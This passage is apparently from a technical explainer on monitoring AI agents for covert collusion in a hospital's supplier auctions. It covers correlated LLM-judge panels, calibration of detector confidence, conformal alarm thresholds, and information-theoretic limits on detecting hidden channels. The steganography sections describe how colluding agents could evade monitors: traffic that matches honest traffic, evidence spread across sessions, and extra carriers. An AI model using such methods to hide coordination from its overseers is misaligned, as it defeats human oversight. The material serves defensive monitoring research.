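For nine detectors with an average correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the panel is worth 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes. Adding more detectors soon adds little, since five are worth 1.95 votes and a hundred are worth 2.52. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, so no panel with this average correlation can be worth more than that.

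### The nine-judge study

These values of k and φ come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Their main task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of two collections of these sentence pairs, MNLI and SNLI, and 1,000 from AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. On a fourth set, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers to a prompt. None of these tasks involves deception or collusion, so 2.18 does not measure how a panel of collusion detectors would perform.

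Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating their votes, drawing each vote separately from the judge's error rates on items of similar difficulty.

| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Simulated independent votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
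| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of independent voting, and the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task. But the hospital would need labelled cases to find the best judge, which was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. On MNLI, all nine gave the same answer to 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. If the judges had voted independently, about 99.98% would have been correct. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, while independence predicts fewer than one.

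People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on these tasks, depending on the collection.

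Buying detectors from different companies may not help much. Two judges from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different companies, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also reduced the number, from 2.18 to 1.94.

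### Newer and larger panels

More capable models are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the panel was worth 1.41 independent votes. Two of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

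Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, each given two prompts, had a lower correlation of about 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent votes. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open-weight judges was worth 3.83. The limit of 2.6 therefore applies to panels as correlated as Kohli's, and a panel with better-chosen members can exceed it.

However, a panel with a higher number of effective votes is not always more accurate. On the same 400 pairs, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. Weak detectors can be fairly independent of one another and still often be wrong. The hospital should choose a panel by its accuracy on labelled cases and use the number of effective votes to decide how much weight to give agreement among its members.

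Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated that a panel of 32 judges provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on three language-inference tasks. They also took panels of the five and seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a separate measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, so the gain came from breaking up groups of strong judges that made the same mistakes.

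### Weighting the votes

A simple majority gives every detector the same weight, so Kohli tried three other formulas to see whether they could recover some of the lost information.

The Dawid–Skene method (1979) needs no labelled cases. It starts from the majority verdicts, estimates how often each judge makes each kind of error, uses those estimates to revise the verdicts, and repeats until the verdicts stop changing. On MNLI it did slightly worse than a majority vote, 70.7% against 72.0%. When most judges make the same mistake, the method treats it as correct and gives less weight to the judges that were right.

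Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the MNLI result to 72.2%. Across the four tasks, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

A single average correlation can also hide which detectors share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues distinguish mistakes that most judges make from mistakes confined to a smaller group. Suppose three of nine detectors start accepting any bid that mentions freight costs. The average correlation across the panel may fall because these three now disagree with the other six more often, even though the majority verdict has become less reliable. If most detectors make the same mistakes, agreement between similar detectors should count for less. If only a small group shares the mistakes, the hospital should look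 at how many detectors outside that group support the verdict.

Hossain and colleagues found no fixed rule that was best in both situations, and they suggest using a small set of trusted examples to choose one. When they applied a procedure for doing this to eight collections of factual claims, it selected an ordinary majority vote every time.

Detectors that examine different evidence might be more independent. One could read messages, another could test whether bids move together, and a third could replay an agent's decisions. An excuse about freight costs that fools the first detector has no effect on the bid statistics. None of these studies tested such a panel, and even independent detectors can't be more accurate than the information in the trace allows.

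### What a unanimous alarm is worth

In an invented example, nine detectors each flag 60% of rigged auctions and 10% of honest ones, and one auction in 1,000 is rigged. All nine flag the same auction, and the hospital wants to know how likely it is to be rigged.

Each alarm is six times as likely in a rigged auction as in an honest one, because 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the detectors are independent, nine alarms multiply the odds of rigging by 6⁹, or about 10.1 million. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 10,088 to 1, a probability of 99.99%.

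If the detectors are as correlated as Kohli's judges, their nine alarms count as 2.18 independent votes. Raising 6 to the power of 2.18 gives about 50, so the odds that the alarms are correct become 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

The 5% is a rough approximation. The formula for effective votes describes the variance of an average, not the probability that all nine detectors raise an alarm. The correlation in this example also comes from language inference and may differ between honest and rigged auctions. If all nine detectors were exact copies, the probability would be 0.6%. The true figure could be anywhere in this wide range, and the hospital has no good reason to assume it is at the top.

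The hospital would do better to measure unanimous alarms directly, by counting how often all nine detectors flag auctions known to be rigged and how often all nine flag auctions known to be honest. Suppose they unanimously flag 40% of the rigged auctions. For a unanimous alarm to mean even a 50% chance of rigging, they could unanimously flag no more than 0.04% of honest auctions. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, the hospital would need to test about 7,500 honest auctions without a single unanimous alarm.

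### Asking a detector how sure it is

Detectors can also state how confident they are in a verdict. They are usually asked for a number from 0 to 100, which they can give with the verdict, in a separate reply afterwards, or at every step of a long investigation. The number normally refers to the verdict, so "honest, 90%" implies a 10% chance of rigging. This differs from the suspect's own confidence, which Asad and colleagues tested as a sign of lying.

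A single confidence score can combine different kinds of doubt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asks an agent for separate scores for its confidence in its next action and for how much of the user's request remains unclear. A collusion detector could similarly separate doubt about what the suppliers did from doubt about whether the hospital's rules forbid it. Gathering more of the trace might settle the first but not the second.

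Researchers usually check stated confidence with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a detector gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.125, compared with 0 for perfect calibration.

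Small models' stated confidence can be far from their actual accuracy. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, answer trivia questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.492 for Qwen and 0.570 for Llama. Altering a few internal components that drove the overconfidence reduced it to 0.111 for Qwen and 0.018 for Llama. The hospital can't alter a supplier's agent in this way, but it could alter a detector that it runs itself from open weights.

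### Calibrated scores that do not help

A score can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not be useful. The monitor that gave every auction a 9% chance of being rigged was almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores didn't help the hospital identify which ones were rigged. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about constant guesses in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

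Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes a constant guess from an informative one. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a rigged auction and 0 for an honest one, so lower is better. On the 1,100 invented auctions used earlier to explain true and false positives, a monitor that gave each band its true share of rigged auctions (80% for high, 31% for medium and 2% for low) would score 0.050. A monitor that gave every auction the overall share would score 0.083, though both would have an ECE of zero.

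Errors can also cancel out. If a detector states 80% confidence in all its verdicts, and is right 95% of the time about familiar suppliers and 65% of the time about an equal number of new ones, its ECE is zero even though 80% is too low for the familiar suppliers and too high for the new ones. Lin and colleagues found something similar in real agent runs of up to 50 steps, where averaging over all stages hid overconfidence late in the run.

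They also show that an agent can be well calibrated at every step and still give little idea of whether the whole run will succeed. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs, the chance is 95%. The agent's confidence at each step is the same in both cases. A detector that rates messages one at a time has the same problem when the hospital wants a single probability for the whole auction.

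### Overconfident scores that still rank cases

A badly calibrated score can still put cases in the right order. Suppose a detector gives three auctions a 99%, 95% and 90% chance of being rigged, when the true chances are 60%, 30% and 5%. The scores are far too high, but an investigator who starts at the top of the list still begins with the auction most likely to be rigged. Overconfidence that preserves the order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

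Recent measurements on agents partly support this. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues had five open-weight models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence at each step. At the final step, this confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than measures based on the models' token probabilities. Halfway through, no measure exceeded an AUROC of 0.60.

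The likely reason is that agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their early confidence referred to a line they later dropped. On the hardest set of web questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. A detector that investigates an auction with search tools might behave the same way, and its confidence would then mean little until it finished investigating. A detector that only reads a complete trace may not have this problem.

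In Lin and colleagues' experiments with four models, however, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Tools can affect confidence too. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how confident a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after it learned to use web search. On one set of maths problems, the average fell from 0.97 to 0.87 after it learned to run code. Search results often contain something that seems to support a wrong answer, whereas a failed calculation is harder to overlook. If the same is true of detectors, the stated confidence of a detector that recomputes figures from the log may be more trustworthy than that of one that searches for background on suppliers. The study used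 a single small model, so this is only a guess.

### Using a second model's probabilities

A language model computes a probability for each word or part of a word before writing it. Companies that sell access to the best models often hide these probabilities, and a buyer could not get them from a supplier's agent anyway. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses a second model's probabilities instead. An open-weight model reads the agent's input and proposed action, then scores the action.

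They tried several scores. The simplest asks the second model whether the action is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Another score measures how likely the exact values in the action, such as a quantity or a date, are under the second model. A variation subtracts how likely those values are without the user's request, because some values are common whatever the user asked for.

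In the clearest test, the same model, Qwen3-32B, judged agents' actions on the same question, and the researchers either asked it for a number from 0 to 100 or read its probability of "yes". Reading the probability raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets and by 0.02 on the sixth. A hospital that runs an open-weight detector could easily switch to reading the probability.

The advantage over the monitored agent's own confidence was usually smaller. Pooled over five datasets, it was 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.043. It was much larger on 139 solutions to hard programming problems, where a large open-weight model's score had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Asking the agent the same thing five times and checking for agreement helped little with the most repetitive agents, because 94% to 96% of their repeated actions were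 identical.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra tested whether tool calls and code were correct, not whether an agent was deceptive. They limit their claims to actions that a reader can judge from the request and the other material provided. A second model might therefore notice that a supplier's agent claimed 4,000 boxes when its stock query returned 400, but not that the agent misstated its lowest acceptable price. Scores based on likelihood can also favour wrong actions over correct ones, because the most natural-sounding action is sometimes wrong. An operator needs labelled cases to find out when this happens.

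### Confidence in a panel's verdict

A panel could also attach a probability to its joint verdict. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, a 2026 paper on panels that answer questions, compares several ways of doing this. One is to show another model all the answers and ask it how likely the most common one is to be right. Another is to train a classifier on how past panels disagreed, using cases with known answers.

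A search found no study that measured how well calibrated a panel's confidence is when it judges deception or collusion. The closest was *WOLF* (2025), in which language models play Werewolf, a party game where a few players secretly work against the rest. It uses the Brier score to check whether players' suspicions of one another can be read as probabilities. However, these suspicions come from individual players, not a panel, and *WOLF* relies on the speaker's own report of whether a statement was deceptive to decide whether a peer judged it correctly.

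A small study of a different detection task suggests what might go wrong. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether texts about computing were written by a person or an AI, and how sure they were. In one part of the study, all 25 texts were written by people before 2020.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Average confidence when wrong | Average confidence when right |
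|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 of 25 | 92% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 of 25 | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 25 | 88% | 84% |

The averages in the table come from the individual verdicts that Burger and colleagues published. Claude and Gemini were more confident in their false accusations than in their correct verdicts. Ignoring every accusation made with less than 85% confidence would have removed only 2 of the 37.

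A majority vote of the three detectors would have wrongly flagged 10 texts, more than Claude or Gemini did alone. All three wrongly flagged the same 5 texts, but if their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 2. The sample is tiny and the tests took place in May and June 2025, so these rates may not apply to current detectors.

### Setting a threshold on honest runs

The hospital can control false alarms without relying on the detectors' stated confidence. It needs a single score for each auction, such as the average of the panel's scores, and a collection of auctions known to be honest. Conformal calibration then sets the threshold from the ranks of those auctions' scores.

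Let n be the number of honest auctions. For a new auction, calculate

p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p is no greater than the target false-positive rate. If the new auction is honest and resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks high enough to set off an alarm is therefore no more than the target. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this argument for alarms on robots and notes that the false-alarm rate falls short of the target by less than 1/(n + 1).

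With 1,000 honest auctions and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm requires a score above the tenth-highest honest score. A threshold anywhere between the tenth and eleventh highest, as in the simpler procedure described earlier, could let the false-alarm rate reach 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

The method does not assume the detectors are independent. If all nine tend to flag the same honest auctions, those auctions have high scores in the collection and raise the threshold. The robot paper also ranks each run by its highest score, which controls false alarms per run even when a monitor checks every step.

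*ConformalGuard* (2026) compared conformal calibration with more common ways of setting a threshold for language models that screen emails for phishing. The other methods missed a 1% target by an average of about 1.2 percentage points, and overshot it by up to 3 points with Claude as the screener. Conformal calibration stayed within the target on emails like those used to set the threshold.

### Why a low false-alarm rate needs so many honest runs

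The smallest possible value of p is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is higher than every honest one. For a target of 0.1%, this minimum must be no more than 1/1,000, so n must be at least 999. With 998 honest auctions, p is always at least 1/999, so the detector can never raise an alarm.

Even 999 honest auctions is a bare minimum, because the guarantee is an average over the collections of honest auctions that the hospital might have gathered. An unlucky collection may contain no unusually high scores and produce a threshold that is too low. With 999 auctions, there is a 37% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the hospital would need 2,995 honest auctions, with the threshold at the highest score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that statisticians had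 worked out sample sizes for this stronger kind of guarantee before anyone used language models as monitors.

The auctions used to set the threshold must also be honest. If one auction in 1,000 is rigged and the hospital uses 999 past auctions without checking them, there is a 63% chance that at least one is rigged. A single rigged auction with a very high score would set the threshold, and the detector would then miss every rigged auction that scored lower.

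The threshold can also fail when new honest auctions differ from the old ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found that a threshold set in the usual way exceeded its stated false-alarm rate when the honest agents' instructions had unfamiliar wording, because those agents scored higher than expected. The hospital could reset the threshold using new honest auctions, without any examples of collusion, but it would have to do so whenever suppliers changed their agents enough to affect the scores.

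### No guarantee about missed cases

Like the simpler procedure, conformal calibration guarantees nothing about how many rigged auctions the detector catches. A detector that scored auctions at random would meet a 0.1% false-alarm target but catch only 0.1% of rigged auctions.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that try to predict when an agent will fail at its task, with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. In 25 of 48 trials, the monitor raised no alarms. The monitors sorted runs into a few risk levels, and so many successful runs reached the highest level that flagging it would have exceeded the limit. One monitor whose levels separated the runs better caught 84% of failures, with false alarms in 9% of successful runs.

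Stated confidence can cause the same problem because language models tend to give a few round numbers. In the study of human and AI texts, nearly all of Claude's scores were either 75% or 85%. If a collusion detector gave its top score to 3% of honest auctions, any threshold that flagged some auctions would flag at least 3% of the honest ones, so a 1% false-positive rate would be impossible. Averaging several detectors' scores, or reading the model's probabilities instead of asking it for a number, would produce more distinct values. Rigged auctions might still not score higher than honest ones. That depends on the evidence, and the hospital can only find out by testing the detector on auctions it knows are rigged.

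## The information limit on detecting a covert channel

A detector can catch a covert channel only if the channel changes something in the record. When covert traffic looks almost the same as honest traffic, no detector that reads it can do much better than guessing. Information theory expresses this as an upper limit on the true-positive rate. This limit rises as the record grows, unless the covert traffic matches honest traffic exactly. It applies only to the record the monitor has, so collecting other evidence can change it.

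### Cachin's model of hidden communication

Steganography means hiding messages in innocent-looking objects, such as letters or photographs. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detecting it as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the agents are honest and the record comes from a distribution P, or they are using a covert channel and it comes from a distribution Q. Each distribution gives the probability of every possible record. In the glove auction, a record is the hospital's whole trace. The monitor is passive, meaning it reads the traffic but does not interfere with it.

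Cachin measures the difference between the two distributions by their relative entropy, or divergence:

ε = Σ P(x) × ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

where the sum runs over every possible record x. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a record can take only two forms, X and Y. Honest agents produce each form half the time, and colluding agents produce X 55% of the time and Y 45%. Then ε is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.005.

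### The ceiling on the true-positive rate

Whatever a monitor computes, it ends up raising an alarm on some possible records and not on others. The probability of those alarm records is the false-positive rate, α, under P and the true-positive rate (TPR) under Q. The difference between these rates cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV), the measure that PoPLi uses, because TV equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of records. Therefore

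TPR ≤ α + TV

In the example, TV is 0.05. A monitor that raises an alarm on every X reaches the ceiling, because it flags 55% of covert records and 50% of honest ones.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses an equivalent result for radio signals hidden in noise. With the best possible test, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1 − TV. That test requires exact knowledge of both distributions, so a real monitor will usually do worse.

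TV is hard to calculate for a long record, but divergence simply adds up over independent parts. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

TV ≤ √(ε/2)

Combining the inequalities gives

TPR ≤ α + √(ε/2)

Ghanem applies this bound to colluding agents but does not claim the inequalities are new. If ε is 0.005, √(ε/2) is 0.05, so a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of colluding pairs. An alarm that goes off at random with the same false-positive rate would catch 1%.

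The true limit is even lower when the monitor must raise few false alarms. An alarm is a summary of the record with only two values, and summarising a record cannot increase the divergence. It follows that

α × ln(α/TPR) + (1 − α) × ln[(1 − α)/(1 − TPR)] ≤ ε

Solving this for ε = 0.005 gives the last column of the table.

| False-positive rate | Ceiling from Pinsker's inequality | Sharper ceiling |
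|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

A high upper bound on detection does not guarantee detection. Once ε reaches 2, √(ε/2) is 1 and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits a monitor's performance. The monitor may still fail because it does not know what to look for, or because it lacks the computing power to find evidence that is in the record. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), then so do near-optimal hiding schemes that fool any observer with realistic computing resources.

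### Why a larger panel does not raise the ceiling

Nine detectors reading the same record still act as a single monitor that either raises an alarm or doesn't. The proof doesn't depend on how a monitor decides, so it covers majority votes, weighted votes, Ghanem's combined detector and models not yet built. Even nine detectors worth nine effective votes could not exceed the ceiling. Independent errors can help a panel get closer to it, which is useful if each detector falls well short.

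For a panel, ε has to cover everything its members read. If one detector reads messages and another reads delivery times, the relevant divergence is that of the messages and times together, which can be larger than the sum of the two separate divergences. In the auctions that Xu and colleagues analysed mathematically, the divergence was zero for each bidder's own history but not for the bidders' joint history. Adding a detector can therefore raise a panel's ceiling only if it reads evidence that the panel doesn't already read.

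### Longer records and the square root law

Colluding agents usually communicate over many rounds, and each round may leave a little evidence. If the rounds are independent and each adds the same divergence, the total divergence after n rounds is n times that of one round.

When the covert rate r (the number of hidden bits reliably passed per round) is low, the divergence in one round typically grows with the square of r. This is because divergence is zero when nothing is hidden and can never be negative, so its graph is flat at r = 0. In the example with X and Y, if colluding agents produced X 51% of the time instead of 55%, the change from honest behaviour would be a fifth as large, but the divergence would be only about a twenty-fifth as large. Bash and colleagues find the same pattern for radio signals, where the divergence grows with the square of the signal's power.

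If c is a constant for how strongly hidden bits disturb the honest pattern, the divergence of the whole record is

ε = n × c × r²

For agents that want to keep ε at a fixed level, this gives

r = √(ε/(n × c))

total hidden bits = n × r = √(n × ε/c)

With ε = 0.005 and an invented c of 0.1, the limits are:

| Rounds | Hidden bits per round | Total hidden bits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.022 | 2.2 |
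| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00022 | 224 |

Under the square root law, the number of bits a sender can hide grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds allow only ten times as many hidden bits. Bash and colleagues proved for noisy radio channels that a sender can pass on the order of √n bits over n uses of the channel while the monitor does little better than guessing. They also proved that if the sender tries to send more than that as n grows, either the monitor will almost certainly detect it or its partner will be unable to read the message reliably. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* tested three real hiding methods and found that they followed the law closely.

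### What the law assumes

In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) warn against treating the law as universal, because how much agents can hide depends heavily on the channel model.

The simple derivation assumes that rounds are independent, which may not be true if suppliers react to one another's last bids. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends the law to traffic in which each element depends on the one before. The behavior of agents with long memories could depend on the past in more complicated ways.

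The law also assumes that the monitor knows exactly what honest traffic looks like. Che and colleagues found that when a channel's noise level is uncertain within a known range, the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to n. Suppose the hospital knows only that honest agents produce X between 45% and 55% of the time. A colluding pair that produces it 55% of the time stays within that range, so a longer record of how often X occurs will not expose the pair. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in real bids, where a longer record did not lower the correlation that a screen had to ignore.

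The limit also depends on whether the partner's copy of the messages is noisy. If the partner receives every message exactly as sent, agents can hide on the order of √n × log n bits instead of √n. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 then allows 20 times as many hidden bits instead of 10 times as many. The error-free case probably describes agents better, because platforms normally deliver text without errors. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the extra logarithm to the lack of noise and cites a proof of the plain square root law for an adversary that adds noise to the traffic.

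Many versions of the law assume that the partners share a secret the monitor lacks. Che and colleagues show that the partners do not need one if the monitor's view is noisier than the partner's. The hospital sees the same text as the suppliers' agents, so its view is no noisier than theirs, but two suppliers could easily have agreed on a secret before the auctions began.

### Hiding that matches honest traffic exactly

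Agents can pass more hidden information if covert traffic has exactly the same distribution as honest traffic. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call this perfectly secure and point out that no statistical test can reliably detect it. With ε = 0, a detector's true-positive rate can't exceed its false-positive rate, α. Observing more rounds doesn't help, because the total divergence stays zero.

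The number of hidden bits then grows in proportion to the record's length, as *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* explains. At a hypothetical rate of half a bit per round, 10,000 rounds would carry 5,000 hidden bits, compared with 22 in the earlier example.

Even a perfectly hidden channel can carry only a limited amount of information, which depends on how unpredictable the honest traffic is. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* bounds the capacity by the entropy (unpredictability) of the covert traffic minus its divergence from honest traffic, all divided by the average message length. If honest agents choose among eight equally likely messages, the entropy is 3 bits, so a message can hide at most 3 bits. If the platform permits only one reply, that reply can't hide anything.

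It is uncertain whether language-model agents could match honest traffic this closely. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that a sender can hide data at a constant rate if it has a complete statistical model of honest traffic and shares a long enough secret with its partner. According to the paper on Markov covers, neither side has perfect knowledge of complex material such as digital media, so perfect hiding is unlikely in practice.

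Agents have one advantage over someone who alters a photograph to hide a message, because they write the traffic themselves. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* attributes a sender's ability to escape the square root law to its control over the innocent-looking material. But an agent also has to react to rivals, prices and tool results as honest agents would, and it may not know how they would react.

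A sender may also have to learn from examples what honest traffic looks like. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) studies a sender that can sample honest traffic but knows little else about it. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the hidden rate, which restricts large secrets much more than small ones. A longer record does not always favour the monitor, because it can also help the sender. Bash and colleagues describe later work in which the sender improves its model of honest traffic as the record grows, and so hides data at a constant rate.

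ε is zero only if the whole record matches, including the bids. A hidden instruction is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a monitor may be able to see that action. In Denamganaï's simulated markets, the scripted remarks alone had a divergence of zero, but the partner changed its prices in response to them. A monitor with both the remarks and the prices could in principle have found evidence that the remarks did not contain.

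### No fixed safe rate for imperfect hiding

Besides the ceiling, Ghanem's paper claims that for each false-positive rate α there is a positive covert rate, r*, below which the true-positive rate tends to α and above which detection becomes feasible. This claim does not follow when hiding is imperfect and the monitor can keep extending its record.

If the agents in the earlier example continue to hide 0.022 bits per round, they are nearly undetectable for 100 rounds, but the evidence keeps accumulating.

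| Rounds | Divergence | Best possible true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 80% |
| 200,000 | 10 | 98% |

The last column uses a normal approximation and assumes the monitor knows both distributions. To stay equally well hidden as the record length n grows, the agents have to reduce their rate in proportion to 1/√n, so no fixed positive rate is safe for every record length.

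A positive r* exists if hiding is perfect. For imperfect hiding, one could define a safe rate for a fixed record length and a stated gain over chance, such as a gain of 0.05 over 100 rounds. Anyone who reports such a rate needs to give both figures.

Ghanem's worked example doesn't make the record length clear. Ghanem writes that a divergence of 0.005 nats "per decision" keeps a monitor within 0.05 of chance. That is correct if a decision means one verdict on the whole record. If it means one bid, 100 independent bids have a total divergence of 0.5 nats, and the ceiling allows a monitor to do up to 0.5 better than chance.

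Ghanem suggests that auditors could use r* as an upper bound on the hidden traffic that might have escaped detection. But a rate measured in short sessions would overstate what imperfectly hidden agents could sustain for years against a monitor that keeps and combines its records.

### Evidence spread across sessions

The monitor benefits from a long record only if it combines the evidence. Suppose the 100,000 rounds in the table are 1,000 sessions of 100 rounds each. A monitor that analyses all the sessions together could catch up to 80% of such pairs with 1% false positives. A monitor that tests each session separately, and raises an alarm whenever any session looks suspicious enough, would need a very strict threshold to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, and would catch less than 2% of the pairs.

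Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, call this kind of detector memoryless. Their example is a program that checks emailed images one at a time and treats the whole sequence as suspicious if any image sets it off. They say detectors typically work this way. They also argue that the amount agents can hide depends as much on the detector as on the channel. The square root law's limits apply to agents facing an ideal monitor, and agents facing a weaker one could pass much more.

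Ghanem recognises that spreading hidden information across sessions is a problem for current methods and suggests two untested responses. The monitor could link sessions through stable agent identifiers and test them together, or run a sequential test that carries weak evidence from one session to the next.

Both would require the hospital to know very accurately how honest suppliers behave. Over 1,000 sessions, suppliers will update their models and freight costs will change. A small error in the hospital's estimate of honest traffic accumulates just as real evidence does, so a long enough record could make honest suppliers look guilty.

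The hospital may also not know when the agents are communicating. Bash and colleagues report that a sender can covertly pass more information when the monitor doesn't know the transmission time, because the monitor has to watch for much longer than the transmission lasts. If two suppliers coordinate in only ten of the 1,000 sessions, the other 990 add noise without adding any evidence of coordination.

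### More carriers should raise the safe rate

Tools give agents more carriers, Ghanem's term for places to hide information. Ghanem claims that extra carriers lower r* and so shrink the range of rates that a monitor can detect. The range does shrink, but by the paper's own definition r* should rise.

With more carriers, the same total rate disturbs each one less. If m independent carriers each have the same constant c and carry an equal share of the hidden bits, the divergence per round is

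m × c × (r/m)² = c × r²/m

With four carriers instead of one, the divergence at a given rate falls to a quarter. Agents that keep ε fixed can then double their rate, so in the earlier example they could hide 4.5 bits in 100 rounds instead of 2.2. The rate below which detection fails, r*, therefore rises.

Elsewhere, the paper makes the same reversal by predicting that strict tool interfaces, such as ones that accept only structured arguments, will raise r*. These interfaces remove carriers, so they should lower r*. The practical advice is still sound, because having fewer places to hide information makes detection easier. But an auditor who used r* as an upper bound on undetected traffic, and accepted the paper's claim about which way it moves, would wrongly conclude that agents with more tools could hide less.

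### When the monitor sees only part of the traffic

The hospital may have only some of the suppliers' messages. Ghanem claims that a monitor that sees a fraction ρ of them gets at most the same fraction of the divergence:

ε_ρ ≤ ρ × ε

This holds if the messages are independent and contribute equally. If 100 such messages have a total divergence of 0.02, 25 of them have a total of 0.005. Ghanem acknowledges that real messages may be correlated but says that positive correlation makes the bound overstate what the monitor learns.

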